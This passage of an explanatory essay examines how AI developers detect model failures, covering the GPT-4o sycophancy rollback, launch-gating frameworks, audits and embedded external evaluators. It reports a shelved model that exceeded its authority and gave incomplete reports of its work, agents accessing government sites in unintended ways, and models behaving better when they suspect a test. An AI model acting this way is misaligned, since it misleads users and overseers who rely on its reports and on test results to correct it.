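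HH would probably have passed this gate even if persuasion had still been on the list, so it would be wrong to blame its removal for the GPT-4o launch. Persuasion is mainly about changing people's beliefs, while a sycophantic model tends to endorse the beliefs they already have. The framework also covers an incremental update only if it might bring the model to a dangerous threshold, which a change of personality was unlikely to do.

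The criteria are poorly suited, though, to mild harms that affect very many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the rollback. If an update seriously injured one in 100,000 of them, that would be 5,000 people, enough to meet the definition of severe harm. It might still fail the requirement that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because OpenAI could withdraw the update before most of the injuries occurred. But to do that, OpenAI would have to notice the harm quickly, and it was not yet counting users in distress.

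OpenAI later brought manipulation back in a weaker form. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists "harmful manipulation" beside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. Manipulation is the only one of the four without tiers of risk, though most of the tiers for loss of control are provisional. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than evals before it.

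This position is reasonable for influence operations, since a campaign may use many accounts to produce messages that each look harmless. It would be a poor reason to skip a launch test for sycophancy, which shows up in single conversations. The category also mainly concerns elections and public opinion, so it doesn't clearly include a chatbot that flatters lonely people.

A finding in cybersecurity, a tracked category, could slow a model's development as well as its release. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed early evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its upcoming Astra model might meet the Critical threshold. If a model reaches that level, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it tested more safeguards, then released GPT-6 Astra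 in September.

### Whether impressions should block a launch

After the rollback in 2025, OpenAI promised to give its testers' judgements more power. It said it would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and that hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems could stop a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measures or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned to let interested users try some models earlier and to add sycophancy evals to the launch process.

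One good reason not to give testers an automatic veto is that they disagree. Only some of OpenAI's testers thought HH felt off, and those who worried about its style did not all describe the same fault. Research reviewed by van der Maden and colleagues suggests that human evaluators interpret qualities such as coherence differently, and that their standards drift as they work. Another reason is that a whole group of testers can miss the same problem, as when a team did not find its chatbot patronising but a young Black woman did.

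Testers can also read only a small share of what a model writes. As one practitioner said, "humans don't scale". If a fault appears in one conversation in 200, a tester who tries 100 conversations has a 39% chance of seeing it. If ten testers try 100 each, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them will see it, but anyone who does may dismiss it as an oddity. Experts in law or medicine are expensive, and another practitioner found that colleagues considered evaluation boring and time-consuming.

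The most serious difficulty is that teams usually don't record testers' false alarms. In the invented example above, testers were uneasy about 20% of sound updates. If they were uneasy about half of them, the probability of sycophancy given the same complaint about HH would be about 18% instead of 35%. OpenAI's postmortem doesn't report how often testers had objected to earlier updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer.

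A company could start keeping this record with little effort. Before seeing the A/B results, each tester would write down what seems wrong and how likely it is to cause trouble. Staff would compare these forecasts with what happened after release. But at five major updates a year, collecting 20 cases would take four years, and perhaps only two or three would involve a serious fault. If testers could block launches, the company would also never learn how the blocked versions would have done with the public.

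These objections show that an impression isn't proof, but they don't justify ignoring it. A complaint from several experienced testers could trigger a short delay and a targeted test. Two practitioners in the CHI study already did something similar with their own impressions. One listed the qualities that made an answer seem good or bad and used the list as evaluation criteria. The other ran the same kind of prompt for different fictional characters and recorded scores out of ten in a spreadsheet. Both still relied on taste, but colleagues could see what they had tested and repeat it.

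### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October in ChatGPT and Codex. It did so even though the model could carry out more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the shelved model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in evals of both behaviors.

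An agent asked to fix one fault in a program might fail in both ways by also deleting some old files and then reporting only the repair. A user who relied on the report would have no reason to look for the missing files. Such failures become more dangerous as people check less of an agent's work.

This is a change from spring 2025, when OpenAI did not require models to pass its deception tests before release. Neither unauthorised actions nor inaccurate reports were among the three tracked categories in that year's framework. A finding about behaviour therefore stopped a release, much as the company had promised after the GPT-4o rollback.

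But the promise also covered impressions that conflict with good metrics, and the GPT-6.1 Astra case didn't test that part. Researchers had eval results to support their concerns, and the news reports mention no A/B test that favored release. Waiting was also relatively easy, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that same month. The company had recently disclosed that some of its agents had accessed American and Australian government websites in unintended ways. IANS notes that the reports don't link those incidents to GPT-6.1 Astra, but another misbehaving agent would have been especially damaging so soon after them.

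Jain's statement doesn't include the scores or the standard the model had to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether the model failed a threshold set in advance or managers weighed the results and decided to wait. The difference matters for later launches because a fixed threshold would still apply when a rival had just released a better model and delay would hurt the company.

OpenAI has also proposed checks well before release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a full safety case, an argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable, like those in aviation and nuclear power, but it was still writing the framework for these in September. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which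 OpenAI published in November, puts alignment tests and close monitoring at the stage when only company staff use a model. These earlier checks can catch an agent that exceeds its authority while it is still working inside the company, which a check at public release cannot do.

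## What adding a metric fixes

After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and Anthropic promised better evals after each of its own incidents. A new test should at least record the same fault the next time it appears. It is less obvious that the fault will become rarer, or that the team will notice the next one sooner.

### From a complaint to a permanent test

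A complaint can get lost at several points before it becomes a test. Someone first has to decide whether it describes one bad answer or a pattern. In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), a manager of a translation system said that having a hundred examples of a problem would make it much easier to get colleagues to accept and solve it. In April 2025, so many people complained about flattery that OpenAI decided within a weekend that there was a pattern. But OpenAI admits that it said too little in its release notes about what had changed, which can't have helped users explain what was wrong.

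To add a metric, engineers have to reproduce the fault and describe it precisely enough for a grader to recognise it. If a sycophancy test only counted praise for bad business plans, a model that disparages everything would get a perfect score, so the test also needs good plans that deserve praise. The team can check the test by running it on the version users complained about and an earlier one they liked. If both get the same score, the test probably doesn't measure what upset users.

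Finally, somebody has to decide whether failing the test blocks a model's release or is a result that staff record and track. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which internal use revealed failures that existing evals had missed, and researchers built new evals from them.

### Who finds untracked failures

Failures that no metric tracks reach a company by several routes.

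| Route | Example | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Users' complaints | ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 | Faults that users like or can't recognise |
| Staff use | The researcher who noticed "goblin" | Uses that staff don't share with customers |
| Journalists | Nearly 50 mental health crises involving ChatGPT | Common faults that make dull stories |
| Lawsuits | Meta's internal survey of bad experiences | Harm that is hard to prove or breaks no law |
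| Outside auditors | Face software's errors on darker-skinned women | Systems that outsiders can't test |

Users can notice failures very quickly, as they did with the GPT-4o update. Staff see fewer kinds of use, but they can act on a suspicion, as the researcher did by asking for goblins to be counted. Journalists can connect the experiences of people who have never met, which the company may have seen as isolated cases.

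Lawsuits are slow, and in Meta's case the company's own survey had already recorded the failure. Meta ran the survey in 2021, and state lawyers were still arguing about the results in 2026. The litigation made that record public and attached a penalty to it, which affects whether a company acts on a failure more than whether it notices one.

Holstein and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how teams learn that a system works worse for some groups of people than for others. They interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. Interviewees often said their teams discovered serious problems only when customers complained or, worse, when the press reported them. A software engineer working on image classification said, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online".

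In the survey, 51% of respondents said it was at least "very" accurate that their teams often found serious issues only after release, despite running user studies. This is partly because the studies are small. A researcher who worked on chatbots could recruit only eight or ten participants at a time. If a group makes up 5% of a product's users, there is a 66% chance that eight randomly chosen users will include nobody from it.

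Among respondents who said their team had found no fairness problems, 80% thought there might be some they had not detected. Only 23% of those asked said their team had fairness metrics, but this was a small group of about 70 people. Interviewees said that, unlike with fairness problems, they looked for security weaknesses without waiting for a complaint.

The researchers found some interviewees by contacting teams whose products had already received bad press. This probably makes press coverage look like a more common way for teams to learn about problems than it is. Those teams may also have been unusually keen to improve, so less motivated teams could be finding even fewer problems themselves.

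More recent cases follow the same pattern. Users' emails alerted OpenAI's leaders to delusional conversations in 2025, and Anthropic credits users' reports for the Claude Code fixes of 2026. But faults that teams catch before launch usually don't lead to a news story or postmortem, so public cases can't show what share of failures teams find without outside help.

### Whose complaints go unheard

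The number of complaints about a fault depends on how many people use the product, how often it fails them and how likely they are to complain. Suppose a product fails 1% of its million English-speaking users, and 2% of the people it fails complain. It also fails 20% of its 20,000 Welsh-speaking users, but only 0.5% of them complain, perhaps because the feedback form is in English. The company gets 200 complaints from English speakers and 20 from Welsh speakers, although the failure rate for Welsh speakers is 20 times as high.

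Dividing each group's complaints by its number of users would help. The complaint rate is 0.02% for English speakers and 0.1% for Welsh speakers, so the smaller group would stand out, though by much less than it should. To calculate these rates, a team must know which group each user belongs to. Many of the teams that Holstein and colleagues interviewed had this information only for whole regions or organisations, if at all. One team working on automated hiring built a tool to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided not to use it because it was unreliable.

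Some people don't complain because they can't tell anything went wrong. A patient who never learns that software gave them a low priority for extra care has nothing to report. Others like the failure. A user who believes ChatGPT has helped them make a great discovery is more likely to thank the company than to complain. Teenagers may give up on a reporting form that doesn't describe what happened to them, as Béjar's team found at Facebook.

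A company can also hear a complaint without being able to act on it. Many customers told one team that its image-captioning system recognised celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified major stars from others. A developer explained that adding more photographs was hard because nobody on the team knew what all of these people looked like. The developer could have corrected a picture of Beyoncé but not one of a Taiwanese star. A metric would have confirmed the problem customers had reported, but the team still would not have known what the missing stars looked like.

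### Companies named in an audit

Some of the best evidence that measuring a failure gets it fixed comes from a follow-up to *Gender Shades*, the audit that found face software was least accurate on darker-skinned women. In December 2017 the auditors sent their results to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ without naming the companies in the paper, and in February 2018 they published the names.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test that August on new versions of the three companies' products. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

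| | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker women, August 2018 | Fall since May 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 1.5% | 19.3 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 4.1% | 30.4 points |
| IBM | Yes | 17.0% | 17.7 points |
| Kairos | No | 22.5% | Unknown |
| Amazon | No | 31.4% | Unknown |

IBM released its new version 66 days after the auditors sent their paper, and the other two companies took about six months. Overall error rates also fell at all three companies, by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, so they did not help darker-skinned women by making the software worse for everyone else. Both tests used the same photographs, so the improvement also shows that poor photographs of darker-skinned people did not make the earlier errors unavoidable.

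The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is much weaker evidence than the before-and-after figures. Nobody had run this test on their products in 2017, so those products may have improved just as much from a worse starting point. The comparison also covers only two companies, and the researchers didn't choose them at random. They picked Amazon after its sales of face recognition to the police became known. They picked Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first audit, so it knew about the problem even though that audit hadn't named it.

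The 5.5-point gap between IBM and Kairos is also fairly small, and chance could explain it. With about 270 darker women in the test, the gap is roughly 1.6 standard errors, assuming the two results are independent. The evidence that naming had an effect comes mainly from Microsoft and Face++.

Even there, other causes are possible. The companies may already have been working on better versions, and awareness of bias in AI was growing across the industry. The companies could also have tuned their products to photographs like those in the audit. The auditors had not given them the test set, but the published paper had enough detail for a company to rebuild it.

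IBM built its own version and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0%. IBM counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. The auditors counted every answer, although they too left out photographs in which the software found no face. A manager at IBM who saw only the company's figure could have concluded that the problem was almost solved.

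The fix also applied to only one task, guessing whether a face is male or female, and better results on that task don't guarantee better results on related ones. A 2019 US government study tested 189 programs, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were between 10 and 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

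Besides supplying a metric, the audit named several rivals at once, gave journalists a clear story and concerned a fault that the companies knew how to reduce, largely by collecting more varied photographs. Meta's survey had none of that publicity, and nobody at Meta had to improve the results. But publicity isn't always necessary. Researchers directly contacted the manufacturer of the health software that underestimated Black patients' needs, and together they found a way to remove most of the bias. Measurement seems to help most when somebody is responsible for the result and has a practical way to improve it.

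### Sycophancy since the tests began

Sycophancy is a useful case for checking whether a test changes anything once companies start using it. GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few months after the rollback, flattered people less, which is consistent with the new attention to sycophancy having worked. But OpenAI had just been publicly embarrassed, so it had strong reasons to reduce flattery even without a test.

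The later complaints that GPT-5 was cold point to a limit of any such test. A company can use a sycophancy score to measure how much flattery it has removed, but not to decide how much user approval it should give up to remove it.

In 2026, Claude's overall sycophancy rate was 9% when people asked for personal guidance, which shows how much sycophancy can remain after a company starts tracking it. This rate can't be compared directly with OpenAI's test results because it depends heavily on the questions and on what the grader counts as flattery.

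Changes in use make the trend harder to interpret. After the rollback, OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Suppose relationship questions grow from 5% to 25% of conversations, while the company reduces sycophancy from 30% to 25% on these questions and from 8% to 6% on everything else. The overall rate still rises from 9.1% to 10.8%. A manager could conclude that the work had failed even though the model had improved on both kinds of question.

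### Tests that describe the last incident

A test built from an incident covers that incident best. In 2025, one of Anthropic's server bugs put Thai characters in English answers. Checking for unexpected characters was a good response, but that check could not have caught Claude Code discarding its own reasoning the following spring. OpenAI acknowledges that its evals will sometimes "lag behind what we learn in practice".

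A team can estimate how far behind it is. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method that grew out of wartime codebreaking, gives the chance that the next incident will be of a kind never seen before:

P(new kind) ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of incidents

If a team has recorded 40 incidents and 18 of them were the only one of their kind, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 45%. Tests for every past incident would leave almost half of future incidents uncovered. This estimate assumes that incidents keep coming from the same mix, so the true figure could be higher if the team switches to a very different model or gains a new group of users.

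Each new test also takes attention from the others. In a half-hour weekly meeting, a team with ten charts can spend three minutes on each. With 60 charts, it has 30 seconds for each, and if each chart has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week, the team will get about 31 false alarms a year. Adding a chart after every incident repeats the mistake of the foreign office Simon described, which bought faster printers without asking whether its staff could read the extra messages.

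The team can keep a test permanently without keeping it on the dashboard, though, by running it before every release and showing the result only if the model fails. This takes almost no attention while the model passes. But a score can slip a little with each release without ever falling below the threshold, so someone should still review the full set of results occasionally.

### When the model suspects a test

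Even a well-chosen test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. A model can suspect a test without changing its behavior, but the possibility that it did change makes a good score harder to interpret.

Let s be the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, f₁ its failure rate when it does and f₂ its failure rate when it doesn't. The overall failure rate is:

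F = s·f₁ + (1 − s)·f₂

Suppose the model fails 1% of the time when it suspects it is being tested and 10% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the measured failure rate is about 1.4%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real conversations, the failure rate with customers is 9.1%. Adding test cases would make the 1.4% estimate more precise but no closer to 9.1%.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of being tested among the main reasons why testing a finished model from outside is not enough. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, also says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that this awareness affects what models do.

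Counting failures in real conversations avoids much of the problem, because there is no artificial test for the model to detect. OpenAI's classifiers for emotional attachment worked this way. But this method finds failures only after they reach users, so it can't replace testing before launch, particularly for failures that could do serious harm the first time they occur.

### Reading conversations and using the product

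Someone who reads raw conversations can notice a fault that nobody has thought to count. A radiologist spotted the missing chest drains by looking at an X-ray model's mistakes, and a researcher found the faulty grader by examining CORE-Bench tasks, both without needing a new metric.

Reading conversations works best for faults that are fairly common but have no name yet. If five people each read 20 conversations a week, they will read 5,200 in a year. They can expect to see a fault about five times if it appears in one conversation in 1,000, but they have only a 5% chance of seeing one that appears in one in 100,000.

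Some of the conversations that staff read should be chosen at random. If staff read only the ones that users complained about, they will miss the users who don't complain. Privacy limits how much a company can read, and conversations that users choose to share are not typical. Teams also have to protect time for this reading, because it produces no figure for the weekly report and is easy to drop when there is a deadline.

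Staff can use a product and still miss its faults. Anthropic plans to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, which should help with faults that differ between versions. But this might not have caught the bug that discarded Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic's engineers missed even when they tried public versions.

Staff also use a chatbot differently from customers. Engineers at an AI company will quickly notice when its chatbot writes bad code, but few of them use it the way a lonely teenager does.

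Better code review is another remedy that doesn't involve adding a metric to a dashboard. Anthropic later gave the faulty change to its automatic code reviewer, along with the other code needed to understand it. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless changes the reviewer would also have flagged, and people would soon stop reading its reports if false alarms were frequent.

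### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders may notice omissions that a company's own staff have stopped seeing. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that the six evaluators received desks and company equipment (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). According to Boero (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

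METR has already used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A team under pressure to release a model might prefer not to make this kind of judgement.

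The redactions can be extensive. Another METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them.

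When a committee of British MPs asked for the full report, Anthropic refused. In a letter to the committee, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. The staff will look at training, evals and use inside OpenAI, and can publicly explain the limits on their work.

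Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has the task closest to the problem of missing metrics. It will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment evals capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms:

- The work lasts six weeks, starting in early December 2026.
- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will report which requests it refused.
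- OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.
- A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings.

Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of the promise.

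Redactions affect whether a company acts on its failures more than whether it learns about them, because its managers can still see everything the evaluators found. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ improved their software after a public audit that rivals could use against them. A company that can redact the most informative evidence faces less of that pressure, even if the evaluators' conclusion remains.

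Funding is another difficulty. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.
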